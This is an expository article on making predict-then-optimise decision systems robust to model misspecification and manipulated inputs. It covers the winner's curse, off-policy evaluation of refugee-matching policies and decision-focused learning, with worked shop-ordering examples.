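# Making learned decision systems robust to wrong models and manipulated inputs

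## What a learned decision system is and where it can fail

A learned decision system combines a model fitted to data with an optimisation rule that uses the model's predictions to choose actions. Navigation software predicts the travel time on each road and computes the fastest route. A fund predicts returns and chooses a portfolio, and a shop predicts demand and decides how much to order. Operations researchers call this pattern predict-then-optimise, and according to *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026), it remains the dominant approach in many applications.

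A learned decision system can fail because its model is wrong in a way that affects the decision, or because someone who gains from its mistakes alters its inputs, its training data or their own behaviour. Making the system robust means limiting the damage in both cases.

### From data to outcome

A shop buys a perishable product every morning at 2 euros a unit, sells it at 10 euros, and throws away what is left at closing time. Its past records are the data. A forecaster fits a model to these records, in this case a probability distribution for tomorrow's demand. An optimiser uses that distribution to choose how much to order, which is the action. The outcome is the day's profit, which also depends on how many customers come.

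Write $x$ for the order and $Z$ for the demand. The profit is $u(x,Z) = 10\min(x,Z) - 2x$, and the shop solves the nominal problem

$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\hat P}\,[\,u(x,Z)\,],$$

where $\hat P$ is the nominal model: the single best-fitting distribution, used as if it were true. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, calls this "as-if optimization". He grants it some appeal when the model is known to be correct, and less when it may not be.

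Each extra unit always costs 2 euros and brings in 10 if somebody wants it, so the shop should keep adding units as long as the chance of selling the next one exceeds 20%, which means ordering the 80th percentile of demand. *A Survey of Contextual Optimization Methods for Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Sadana, Chenreddy and colleagues, 2023) covers a study that uses data from a large German bakery chain to predict such a percentile directly, without first forecasting the whole distribution.

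A real shop would also look at the weather and the day of the week. A policy is a rule that maps what the system observes to the action it takes, such as "order 130 if the forecast is sunny, otherwise 90". Solving the nominal problem again for each observation also defines a policy. Sadana and colleagues note that this policy would be the best possible if the predicted distribution were right for every observation.

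Regret measures how far short a decision falls. It is the value of the best available decision minus the value of the decision taken, both reckoned under the true distribution $P$:

$$R(x) = \max_{x'} \mathbb{E}_P[u(x',Z)] - \mathbb{E}_P[u(x,Z)].$$

The shop cannot compute its own regret because it does not know $P$. Regret is useful for analysing methods and for simulations in which the analyst has chosen $P$.

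### Noise, misspecification and shift

Suppose demand is 80 units on nine days out of ten and 180 on the tenth, when a nearby stadium hosts a match. The shop doesn't know about the matches. The 80th percentile of demand is 80, and ordering 80 units earns 640 euros a day.

The shop can order the 80th percentile of past demand without assuming anything about the shape of the demand distribution, but sampling noise can make that order too large. With ten days of records, there is a 7% chance that three or more were match days, in which case the shop orders 180, earns 540 on average and has a regret of 100. With a hundred days of records, the chance of the same mistake is below one in a thousand.

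If the shop fits a bell curve instead, then with unlimited data the fit settles on the true mean, 90, and the true standard deviation, 30. The 80th percentile of that curve is about 115. Ordering 115 earns 605 euros a day, a regret of 35, and another ten years of records will not reduce that regret. The cause is misspecification, which means that no model in the chosen family matches the process that produces the data.

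Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) prove a bound with the same split in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, for a method that picks the model's parameters by the cost of the decisions they lead to. If costs are bounded and certain other assumptions hold, regret is, with high probability, at most the sum of two parts. The first is the regret of the best decision the model family can produce, which does not depend on the amount of data. The second is an error that falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records.

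Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, say that a model family rarely contains the truth in practice, so the useful question is how much harm the error does. The harm depends on the decision. If the product cost 6.30 euros a unit instead of 2, the shop would want the 37th percentile, which on the wrong bell curve happens to be 80, the right answer. Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, complained that statisticians learn early that all models are wrong but get little formal guidance on how this affects their decisions.

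Uncertainty can remain even without noise or misspecification. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) separates statistical imprecision from identification problems, which persist however large the sample grows. The shop has an identification problem if its till records sales and not demand. If it stocks 80 units every day and always sells out, its records fit any distribution in which demand never drops below 80. The right model may well be in the family, but the shop cannot identify it from these records.

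Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was fitted to and the data it is used on. If the stadium gets a second team and three days in ten become match days, the best order jumps from 80 to 180, and a model fitted to last year's records will miss the change. *The Nonstationary Newsvendor with (and without) Predictions* (2023) studies a shop whose average demand $\mu_t$ changes from period to period and which receives a prediction $a_t$ of that average before each order. The paper measures forecast quality by the total error $\sum_t |a_t-\mu_t|$ and assumes that the shop does not know in advance how fast this total will grow. That assumption seems realistic, because a forecast's past accuracy is evidence of its future accuracy only to the extent that conditions stay the same.

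### Where the chain breaks

| Place on the chain | What goes wrong | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Records are incomplete, or someone corrupts them | Sold-out days hide lost customers; a clerk enters false sales |
| Fit | Sampling noise; wrong model family | Ten days of records; a bell curve for demand with two peaks |
| Optimiser | Selection of errors | The shop promotes the product whose forecast is too high |
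| Input on the day | Distribution shift; someone alters an observation | A new team at the stadium; false reservations |
| Outcome | People or opponents respond to the rule | Regulars reserve more than they want, to be sure of stock |

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) describes the standard forms of two kinds of manipulated input, adversarial examples and corrupted records. Adversarial examples are existing data points that someone has perturbed to mislead a model into a wrong prediction. The oldest formal account of corrupted records, published by Peter Huber in 1964, assumes that the data come from a mixture of the true distribution and an arbitrary contaminating one. Newer accounts assume that someone can replace a fraction of the data points after they are collected, which is closer to what a person with access to the database could do.

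Analyzing a hostile party requires a threat model, which states what the adversary knows, what they can change and by how much, and what they want. Suppose the shop's forecast uses online reservations, and its supplier wants it to order more. The supplier knows that reservations affect the forecast but not how much weight they carry. He can place up to twenty false reservations a day but cannot tamper with the till. If each one adds two units to the order, he can add at most 40 units a day, which gives him 80 euros in extra sales and, on an ordinary day, costs the shop 80 euros in waste.

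The right defence depends on every part of the statement. For example, a deposit on reservations would stop this supplier but not one who can edit the sales records. Testers can't check a claim that a system is robust unless it comes with a threat model.

### Why average accuracy does not bound the loss

A model that is accurate on average can still lead to a bad decision. Suppose a shop has 100 products and room to promote one of them. Promoting any of 99 products would earn 50 euros, and promoting the other would earn nothing. The model is exactly right about the 99 but predicts 100 euros for the other one, so its average error is only 1 euro per product. The optimiser picks the product with the highest prediction, and the shop earns nothing when it could have earned 50 euros. If the shop had chosen at random, it would have earned only 50 cents less than the best choice on average.

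The optimiser chooses which inputs the model evaluates, and it favours those with high predictions. Picking the highest of several noisy estimates favours overestimates, an effect known as the winner's curse or the optimiser's curse.

A bound on the largest error does help. Let $U(x)$ be the true value of action $x$ and $\hat U(x)$ the predicted value, and suppose they differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action. If $x^*$ is the best action and $\hat x$ the one chosen, then

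$$U(x^*) - U(\hat x) \;\le\; \hat U(x^*) + \varepsilon - \hat U(\hat x) + \varepsilon \;\le\; 2\varepsilon,$$

because $\hat x$ has the highest predicted value. An average error of $\varepsilon$ over $N$ actions gives no such protection, since it leaves room for a single error of $N\varepsilon$.

A good decision also does not require an accurate model. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) gives an example with two roads between the same two points and twenty observations of each road's cost. Each cost is a curved function of one observed quantity, but the model uses a straight line for each road. Lines fitted by least squares follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so the traveller takes the more expensive road for a range of values of that quantity. Other lines fit the data badly but cross in the right place, and they lead to the right choice on all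 twenty observations. In this kind of problem, multiplying every predicted cost by a thousand would not change any decision.

An adversary exploits averages much as the optimiser does, but by choosing inputs. Test accuracy is an average over some distribution of inputs, and an attacker doesn't have to draw from that distribution. If a fraud filter errs on one payment in a thousand, a thief who finds a payment it wrongly approves can submit it repeatedly.

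### Nature, adversaries and the worst case

Decision theorists use "nature" to mean whatever determines the outcome without regard for the decision-maker, such as the weather. The supplier, however, deliberately targets the shop with his false reservations. If the shop knew the true distribution, it would be right to plan for the average case against nature and the worst case against the supplier.

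It doesn't know it. It has a set $S$ of possibilities that it cannot rule out, and an optimiser that tends to land where the model errs in the flattering direction. A guarantee that holds for every member of $S$ is a guarantee about the worst member, so the shop looks for

$$\max_x \min_{s\in S} w(x,s),$$

where $w(x,s)$ is the value of action $x$ if $s$ is the true state. Against an adversary the formula is the same and the reading more literal: the shop commits to a rule, the adversary studies it, and he picks the $s$ within his reach that hurts most.

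The same formula covers ignorance of nature and manipulation by an adversary, but the two differ in practice. More data can shrink the set that represents ignorance of nature, but not the adversary's set, which depends on his access and budget. Worst-case protection is also more likely to be overcautious against nature, because nothing pushes the world towards the worst member of the set. Even an adversary may not choose the worst member, since the supplier is trying to make sales rather than ruin the shop.

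The formula is Abraham Wald's maximin rule. Manski recounts that Wald, in work from 1939 to a 1950 treatise, treated any procedure that turns data into an action as a function and judged it by its expected result in every state considered possible. Maximin is one way to rank these functions. A shop that knows only that demand will be either 80 or 180 would order 80 under maximin, which secures 640 euros at either level of demand. If it instead minimised its largest possible regret, the shortfall from the best order for the actual demand, it would order 160 and fall 160 euros short in either case. Neither rule uses probabilities of demand, but the second leads to an order twice as large.

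Kuhn and colleagues trace how the idea developed. In 1958 Herbert Scarf studied this stock-ordering problem for a shop that knows only the mean and variance of demand. He looked for the order quantity that does best under the worst distribution with that mean and variance. The set of possible distributions is now called an ambiguity set. From the 1960s control engineers developed robust control, the design of controllers that keep a machine performing acceptably when its parameters vary. In 1973 Allen Soyster dropped probabilities and optimised against the worst parameter value in a given range, called an uncertainty set. His robust optimisation was neglected until the late 1990s.

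Methods in this tradition depend on what $S$ includes. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020) observe that work following Wald often assumes the correct model is among those the decision-maker has listed. They question this assumption and propose a rule that also considers unlisted models, giving them less weight the further they are from the listed ones. The robust-decision literature typically starts from one model and seeks decisions that hold up across a neighbourhood around it. Manski objects that authors often do not state whether this neighbourhood covers everything they consider feasible.

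The shop example supports his point. Suppose the shop protects itself against every bell curve of demand with a mean between 85 and 95 and a standard deviation between 25 and 35. The worst of these has the lowest mean and the widest spread, and the best order against it is 114, compared with 115 without protection. The true demand has two peaks, so it isn't in the set, and the regret falls only from 35 euros a day to 34.

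## Estimating what a chosen decision is worth

A shop considering a new decision rule wants to know how much more it would earn. The shop usually already has an estimate, because the optimiser computed a predicted value for the action it recommends. That estimate tends to be too high because of the winner's curse, even when every prediction behind it is right on average.

### The winner's curse

Suppose the shop with 100 products would earn exactly 50 euros from promoting any one of them. The shop doesn't know this, so it estimates each product's value, with an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 10 euros. The highest of the 100 estimates will be about 75 euros on average. The shop promotes that product, expecting about 75 euros, and earns 50. It loses no money by choosing that product, since all the products are equally good, but its estimate of the earnings was about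 50% too high.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, showed that this disappointment does not depend on any flaw in the individual estimates. Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $V_i$ an unbiased estimate of it, so that $\mathbb{E}[V_i\mid\mu]=\mu_i$. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $j$ the option that is truly best. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a one-line proof:

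$$V_{i^*}-\mu_{i^*}\;\ge\;V_{i^*}-\mu_j\;\ge\;V_j-\mu_j.$$

The first step holds because no option is truly better than $j$, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than $i^*$. The right-hand side averages zero because $j$ does not depend on the estimates. The disappointment on the left-hand side therefore averages zero or more.

The size of the overestimate depends on the number of options. If the true values are equal and the errors are independent and normal, with mean zero and standard deviation one, the highest of $n$ estimates exceeds the true value by less than $v$ with probability $\Phi(v)^n$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. On average, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 for 3 options, 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100.

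The curse weakens when one option is clearly better than the rest. With three options whose true values are $-1$, 0 and 1, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. The original article reported 0.22, but Smith and Winkler published a correction in 2007 after a reader found an error in their simulation. The curse also weakens when the options share their errors. If the shop overestimates tomorrow's footfall, it overestimates every product, and picking the highest estimate does not increase that error.

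### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true values before anyone has seen the estimates. In the simplest case the true values are normal with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and the error of estimate $i$ is normal with variance $\sigma_i^2$. The corrected value is the posterior mean,

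$$m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_i^2}\,(V_i-m).$$

If the prior and the error variances are right, this is the average true value given all the estimates, whatever they turn out to be. It is therefore still right on average for the option chosen using those estimates, so the expected disappointment is zero.

When all the errors have the same variance, shrinking lowers the estimated value of the chosen option but doesn't change the ranking. When the variances differ, shrinking can change which option is chosen. With $m=50$ and $\tau=10$, a product estimated at 80 euros with a standard error of 20 shrinks to 56, while one estimated at 66 with a standard error of 5 shrinks to 62.80, so the shop should promote the second.

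The weakness of this method is that it needs a prior, and Ben-Haim asks where one is supposed to get it. In the example of the hundred equal products, the true $\tau$ is zero. A shop that assumed $\tau=10$ would shrink its winning estimate from 75 euros to 62.50, which removes only half of the curse. The shop could have noticed the mistake, because the variance of the estimates across products should be about $\tau^2+\sigma^2$, and here it would be only about $\sigma^2$. A hundred comparable products are enough to estimate $\tau$ this way, but three are too few. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes a more flexible prior for companies that run many experiments, with an extra factor for each experiment so that some estimates shrink more than others.

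The formula also needs $\sigma_i$, which analysts usually take from a standard error. The standard error measures sampling noise but leaves out error from misspecification, so the shop would shrink its estimates too little.

### Grading a policy with a predictive model

The value of a decision is harder to estimate when the decision is a policy that treats each person differently. In 2018 Kirk Bansak and colleagues proposed that resettlement agencies use a model to choose an American city for each arriving refugee, to raise the share who find work within 90 days. The agencies' records show whether each refugee found work in the city where the agency sent them, but not whether they would have found work elsewhere.

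The usual way round this is to fill in the missing outcomes with a predictive model. Write $X_i$ for what the agency knows about person $i$, $g(X_i)$ for the city that the new policy picks, and $\hat\mu(x,a)$ for the predicted chance of work of a person with features $x$ in city $a$. Model-based evaluation reports

$$\hat J_{\text{MB}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\hat\mu\big(X_i,g(X_i)\big).$$

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, argue that nobody should rely on this number. They searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* by keyword and found 875 papers. The language model GPT-5.2 screened the titles and abstracts and kept 111, which the researchers read in full. Fifty-five of them estimated a model from data, optimised a decision with it and reported the improvement. Fifty-three of those measured the improvement with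 a predictive model, and 35 of the 53 used the same model that had chosen the policy. Only nine gave a confidence interval, and none of the nine accounted for the optimisation. The screen looked for abstracts that advertise a gain, so the counts describe such papers in one journal, not applied work in general.

Many of the papers gave no defence of the method. Bastani and colleagues sort the defences they did find into four:

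- the model is accurate on held-out data, stable when refitted, and calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the people to whom it gives a 30% chance do find work;
- the past assignments were random;
- the model family is rich enough to contain the truth;
- one half of the data chose the policy, and a second model fitted to the other half graded it.

An accurate model fitted to randomised data, or a model from a rich enough family, should make predictions with little bias. Splitting the sample then makes the grading model's errors independent of the policy, which seems to remove the optimiser's curse that Smith and Winkler described.

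Let $R(x,a)=\hat\mu(x,a)-\mu(x,a)$ be the grading model's error, where $\mu$ is the true chance of work. Even with separate samples, the expected value of $\hat J_{\text{MB}}$ exceeds the policy's true value by the average of $R(X,g(X))$. Accuracy checks do not measure this average because they cover past actions, while the new policy favours actions whose chance of work the model overestimates. A second sample does not help if both models overestimate in the same cases.

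The first counterexample in the paper uses a misspecified model. Suppose the benefit of a treatment rises in a straight line from 0 at dose 0 to 100 at dose 0.99, then drops to 0 at dose 1. An analyst with unlimited data on doses assigned uniformly at random fits a straight line through the origin. Its typical error is about 6, which looks excellent. But the fitted line keeps rising, so the optimiser picks dose 1, where the model predicts a benefit of 99.5 and the true benefit is 0. Splitting the data does not help, because each half produces the same line.

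A rich model family carries the same danger because it needs regularisation, a penalty that holds coefficients near zero unless the data clearly support them. In the second counterexample, $x$ describes a person, and the outcome is $bx$ plus noise whether the person goes to city A or city B. The model has one coefficient for $x$ and another for $x$ in city B. Nearly everyone in the records went to B, so these two predictors are almost identical in the data, and the penalty gives each a coefficient of $b/2$. Predictions for B are right because the two coefficients add up to $b$, but predictions for A use only one of them. With $b=10$, a person with $x=-1$ has a true outcome of $-10$ in either city, yet the model predicts $-5$ in A. The policy therefore sends everyone with a negative $x$ to A, and its estimated average gain is about $0.2b$, when the true gain is zero.

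All four defences hold in this second example. Bastani and colleagues grant that the bias disappears with unlimited data if the model family includes the true model. In their proof, they keep the bias from disappearing by making city A rarer as the sample grows. This seems realistic, since people with larger datasets are also tempted to target smaller groups.

### A simulation with nothing to gain

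To see how large the false gain might be, the same researchers built an artificial version of the refugee problem. They drew refugees' characteristics and the sizes of 43 locations from figures in the 2018 study. Each person's chance of work was the average of a personal score and a location score. Under this rule, the expected number of people who find work is the same whoever goes where, provided every location is full. For example, if two people have scores of 0.8 and 0.2 and two cities have scores of 0.6 and 0.2, one matching gives chances of 0.7 and 0.2 and the other gives 0.5 and 0.4. Both add up to 0.9.

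In each run, the researchers trained a model on 33,000 refugees, optimised the placement of 1,000 more and used the same model to estimate the gain in employment. Boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and were the model type used in the 2018 study, produced false gains of around 60%, within the 22% to 75% range of published estimates for refugee matching. The false gains were smaller with the other two model types, a penalised logistic regression and a random forest, though the relative size of the gains changed with the set-up.

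When the policy was graded with models fitted to resampled copies of the training data, most of the false gain disappeared for the random forest and some of it for the boosted trees, but it grew for the logistic regression. The refitted regressions had the same error as the original, so their agreement was not evidence that the gain was real.

The simulation shows that the method can report a large gain where none exists. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that the real matching policies fail. Determining whether they do requires an estimate based on what happened to actual refugees.

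### Weighting the records

Inverse probability weighting uses only the records in which the past action happens to agree with the new policy. It counts each of them more heavily the less likely that action was. Let $A_i$ be the action taken, $Y_i$ the outcome and $\pi(a\mid x)$ the probability with which the old procedure chose action $a$ for a person with features $x$. The estimate is

$$\hat J_{\text{IPW}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{\mathbf 1\{A_i=g(X_i)\}}{\pi(A_i\mid X_i)}\,Y_i .$$

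It is right on average because a record agrees with the policy with probability $\pi$ and then counts $1/\pi$ times.

Suppose the shop gave a coupon to each customer with probability ¼, at random. It now considers giving coupons to all new customers and to no regulars. Four records look like this:

| Customer | Past action | Probability | New policy | Spent (euros) | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
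| New | Coupon | ¼ | Coupon | 12 | 48 |
| New | None | ¾ | Coupon | 6 | 0 |
| Regular | None | ¾ | None | 9 | 12 |
| Regular | None | ¾ | None | 15 | 20 |

The weighted amounts add up to 80, so the estimate is 20 euros per customer, more than anybody spent. Four records are too few for a reliable estimate, and the first one dominates the sum. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights (4, 4/3 and 4/3) instead of by $N$, which gives 12 euros. It has a small bias, but its estimate always stays within the range of the observed outcomes.

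Doubly robust estimation, also called augmented inverse probability weighting, starts from the model's prediction and uses the matching records to correct it:

$$\hat J_{\text{DR}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left[\hat\mu\big(X_i,g(X_i)\big)+\frac{\mathbf 1\{A_i=g(X_i)\}}{\pi(A_i\mid X_i)}\big(Y_i-\hat\mu(X_i,A_i)\big)\right].$$

Suppose the model predicts that a new customer with a coupon will spend 10 euros and a regular customer without one will spend 12. Based on the model alone, the policy's estimated value is 11 euros. The first customer spent 2 euros more than predicted, and this difference is multiplied by four, so that row contributes 10 + 4 × 2 = 18 euros. The other rows contribute 10, 8 and 16 euros, and the estimate is the average of all four, 13 euros.

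The estimate is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the probabilities or the model is right. When the probabilities are right, the correction cancels the model's error on average, however bad the model is, and when the model is right, the corrections average zero even if the probabilities are wrong. A good model also makes the estimate vary less by chance. If the first customer had happened not to get a coupon, the plain weighted estimate would have dropped from 20 euros to 8, but the doubly robust one only from 13 to 11.

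Neither estimate is safe from the winner's curse if the same records also chose the policy, so the analyst must set the evaluation records aside beforehand. There are other ways to fail:

- **Unknown probabilities.** If staff gave coupons to customers who looked ready to spend, the weighting credits the coupon with the staff's judgement. The analyst can estimate the probabilities from recorded features, but this does not help if the staff acted on something that nobody wrote down.
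- **Actions never tried.** If no new customer ever got a coupon, no record matches the policy for new customers. Weighting then has no information about them, and the doubly robust estimate falls back on the model's prediction.
- **High variance.** With known probabilities, a doubly robust record adds $\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}(Y_i-\hat\mu)^2$ to the variance of the sum, where $\pi$ is the probability of the action the policy wants. If 43 cities were equally likely, the factor in front would be 42, and only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would have gone to the recommended city by chance.

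Both methods also assume that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. Refugee matching could break this assumption if the policy sent so many cooks to one town that they competed for the same jobs.

### What happened with the real refugees

Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the refugee-matching researchers before publishing it, and report that the researchers responded by developing model-free estimates. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) published these estimates in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, using records from a large American resettlement agency. According to the researchers, the agency's staff placed refugees without ties in the country in ways unrelated to the refugees' expected outcomes.

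With the data and models of the 2018 study, in which 33.7% of refugees found work, the model-based estimate of the gain was 13.2 percentage points. Weighting gave 14.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 28.8. The doubly robust estimate was 9.6 points, with an interval from −4.5 to 23.6. To reduce the variance, the researchers merged all locations that received less than 1% of refugees into one group. The policy could assign people to this group, and they were then distributed at random among its locations. The doubly robust estimate rose to 14.6 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 27.7.

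Newer data with a different model gave smaller gains. Every estimate was positive across all ten set-ups in the reply, but the interval for plain weighting included zero in four of them. In the least favourable set-up, weighting estimated a gain of 1.6 points, while the model predicted 7.8.

Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the 2018 results. They suggest that regularisation made their models understate how much the best city differs from person to person, so the models may have underestimated the gain. In the second counterexample, regularisation instead produced a false difference between cities. Either error can occur, and it is impossible to tell which from the model's accuracy.

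The reply is good evidence that matching helps, but weaker evidence of how much, because the intervals on the original data include both almost no gain and twice the gain the model predicted. The set-ups also share many of the same refugees, so their agreement is weaker evidence than ten separate confirmations would be.

### Correcting the bias by formula

The shop's ordering problem is easier in one respect, because a shop that records demand can work out what any order would have earned on any past day without filling in missing outcomes. The only bias comes from using the same days to choose the order and to evaluate it.

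For such problems Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, derive a correction. Let $h(x;\xi)$ be the cost of decision $x$ when the uncertain quantity turns out to be $\xi$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters fitted to $n$ observations, which determine the decision $x^*(\hat\theta)$. Each observation pulls the parameters a little in its own favour, by about $\mathrm{IF}(\xi_i)/n$, where $\mathrm{IF}$ is the influence function. That pull lowers the cost on the observation itself but not on a new day. The corrected estimate takes it out:

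$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h\big(x^*(\hat\theta);\xi_i\big)-\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla_\theta h\big(x^*(\hat\theta);\xi_i\big)^{\!\top}\mathrm{IF}(\xi_i).$$

Suppose the shop forecasts tomorrow's demand as the average of ten past days, and its loss is the square of the forecast error. If demand has a standard deviation of 30, the average loss will be about 810 on those ten days but 990 on a new day. The correction adds twice the first figure divided by ten, or 162, which brings the estimate to 972. The remaining gap of 18 shrinks with the square of the number of records. When the decision is the choice of a statistical model and the loss measures its lack of fit, the formula reduces to Akaike's information criterion.

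Cross-validation is the simpler alternative. It repeatedly sets aside part of the data, makes the decision from the rest and tests it on the part set aside. With five parts, the estimate is slightly pessimistic because each decision uses only four fifths of the data. Setting aside one observation at a time nearly removes that bias but requires solving the optimisation problem $n$ times. Iyengar and colleagues compared these methods for choosing how cautious a portfolio of 40 assets should be, using 100 observations. The uncorrected average understated the cost and five-part cross-validation overstated it, while the criterion was accurate enough to identify the best setting.

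The criterion requires independent observations and enough mathematical knowledge of the problem to compute the gradient and the influence function. The decision must also not affect $\xi$. A shop whose large displays attract customers would violate that condition.

A different correction suits experiments that compare a few options applied to everybody. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), in *Inference on Winners*, construct confidence intervals that remain valid for the option that came out best. Bastani and colleagues accept such corrections for these experiments, because the average outcome under each option is an unbiased estimate, but reject them for policies that depend on individual features, where the analyst needs a model that introduces its own bias.

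### Trial, weighting or correction

The choice of estimation method depends first on whether a different decision would have changed the recorded data. If it would not, as with demand or market returns, cross-validation or a bias formula is enough, and an experiment would waste money unless conditions are shifting.

If the decision does affect the outcome, the analyst should next check how past actions were chosen. If they were assigned at random with known probabilities, a doubly robust estimate on held-out records is the natural choice. The analyst should count the matching records before looking at any outcomes. Bastani and colleagues warn about "medium data", which is enough to fit a model that looks accurate but too little for weighting to show that the model is wrong. They include the roughly 30,000 records of refugee matching in this class. Simplifying the policy sometimes helps, as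 merging the small locations did. Other methods take evaluation into account when choosing the policy, for instance by maximising a lower bound on the improvement instead of the improvement itself.

A trial is the best option when past actions were not random, when the policy uses actions that nobody has tried, or when the weighted interval is too wide to act on. Half the people get the old policy and half the new one, so every record is informative. A trial needs about 1,450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in employment from 34% to 39%. Its confidence interval would be about 7 points wide, compared with 28 for the doubly robust estimate on the original refugee data. The organisers would also have to divide the places in each city between the groups, or the new policy could look good because its group took the best places from the other group.

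The winner's curse also applies to trials. If the agency tests ten policies and announces the result of the best, that result is the highest of ten noisy estimates, so the agency needs shrinkage, a corrected interval or a second trial of the winner. If the agency cannot run a trial and has no data from random assignments, it can still use the model to choose a policy, but it should not promise the gain that the model predicts.

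## Fitting a model that cannot match reality exactly

Analysts can improve a policy, not just estimate its value fairly, by changing how they fit the model. When the model family is misspecified, every model in it is wrong, and the training objective determines which one the optimiser will use.

The usual objective is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters under which the records were most probable. Write $p$ for the true density and $p_\theta$ for the model's density with parameters $\theta$. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood maximises

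$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta(Z)] = \mathbb{E}_P[\log p(Z)] - \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\log\frac{p(Z)}{p_\theta(Z)}\right].$$

The last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, written $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\theta)$. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The term before it does not depend on $\theta$, so maximum likelihood converges to the member of the family with the smallest divergence from the true distribution.

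That member need not give the best decisions. Suppose the shop, which has a match day one day in ten, must choose between a model that puts the chance of a match at 25% and one that puts it at 1%. The divergences are 0.072 and 0.144, so with enough data maximum likelihood picks the first. The shop orders 180 units whenever the estimated chance of a match is above 20%, so with this model it earns 540 euros a day on average. With the second model it would have ordered 80 and earned 640. The divergence heavily penalises a model that gives match days a probability near zero, but the order depends only on whether the model's probability of a match is above 20%.

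### A straight line for a curved benefit

Suppose $x$ is a measurement spread evenly between −1 and 1, and treating a person with measurement $x$ gives a benefit of $x^2-0.3$. Treatment helps people at both ends and harms those in the middle. An analyst fits a straight line and treats everyone whose predicted benefit is positive. If the model assumes normal errors with constant variance, maximum likelihood gives the same line as least squares.

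The curve is symmetric, so the least-squares line is flat. It sits at the average benefit, $\tfrac13-0.3=0.033$, and the analyst treats everyone. A sloping line could instead express the rule "treat if $x>t$", which is worth

$$\frac12\int_t^1 (x^2-0.3)\,dx$$

per case. This is highest at $t=\sqrt{0.3}\approx0.548$.

| Model | Mean squared error | Whom it treats | Value per case |
|---|---|---|---|
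| $0.033$ (least squares) | 0.0889 | Everyone | 0.033 |
| $x-0.548$ | 0.760 | $x>0.548$ | 0.071 |
| $0.01\,(x-0.548)$ | 0.0904 | $x>0.548$ | 0.071 |
| $x^2-0.3$ (the truth) | 0 | Both ends | 0.143 |

The third model's squared error is less than 2% higher than the first's, but the third model is worth more than twice as much. An analyst choosing between them by squared error would keep the first.

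### Fitting the model to the decision

Write $c(w,z)$ for the cost of decision $w$ when the uncertain quantity turns out to be $z$, and $w_\theta$ for the best decision if model $\theta$ were true. Estimate-then-optimise fits the model by maximum likelihood and then computes $w_\theta$. Integrated learning, also called decision-focused learning, picks the parameters whose decisions would have cost the least on the records:

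$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n c(w_\theta,z_i).$$

When the shop fitted a bell curve by maximum likelihood, it ordered 115 units and earned 605 euros a day. With integrated learning, it would instead fit a bell curve whose 80th percentile is 80, such as one with a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 30. This curve describes demand poorly, since demand averages 90, but it leads the shop to order 80 units and earn 640 euros a day.

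The fit is good only for the decision it was made for. If the wholesale price rose to 6.30 euros and the shop did not refit, it would order the 37th percentile of the new curve, which is 45, and earn about 167 euros a day. With the maximum-likelihood curve, it would order 80 and earn 296 euros.

A third method, sample average approximation, uses no model family and picks the decision that would have cost the least on past days. For the shop, this gives the same order as integrated learning, because any order is the 80th percentile of some bell curve. Sample average approximation is harder to use when the decision depends on features such as weather, weekday and reservations, because few past days match today on all of them.

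### The SPO loss and its surrogate

In many problems the cost is a sum, such as the travel times of the roads on a route. Let $c$ be the vector of true costs, $\hat c$ the predicted costs and $w(\hat c)$ the decision with the lowest predicted cost. Elmachtoub and Grigas call the regret caused by a prediction the SPO loss, after "smart predict, then optimise":

$$\ell_{\text{SPO}}(\hat c,c)=c^\top w(\hat c)-c^\top w(c).$$

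This loss is hard to minimise. If road A is 4 minutes faster than road B, the loss is 0 for every prediction that puts A ahead and 4 for every prediction that puts B ahead. Small changes to the model usually leave the loss unchanged, so gradient descent, which follows the slope of the loss, has no slope to follow. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore train on a surrogate, which they call SPO+:

$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat c,c)=\max_w\,(c-2\hat c)^\top w+2\hat c^\top w(c)-c^\top w(c).$$

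SPO+ is convex in the prediction and never lower than the SPO loss. The second property follows from replacing the maximising $w$ with $w(\hat c)$, which cannot raise the value of the expression. The result is the SPO loss plus $2[\hat c^\top w(c)-\hat c^\top w(\hat c)]$, and the bracket cannot be negative because $w(\hat c)$ has the lowest predicted cost.

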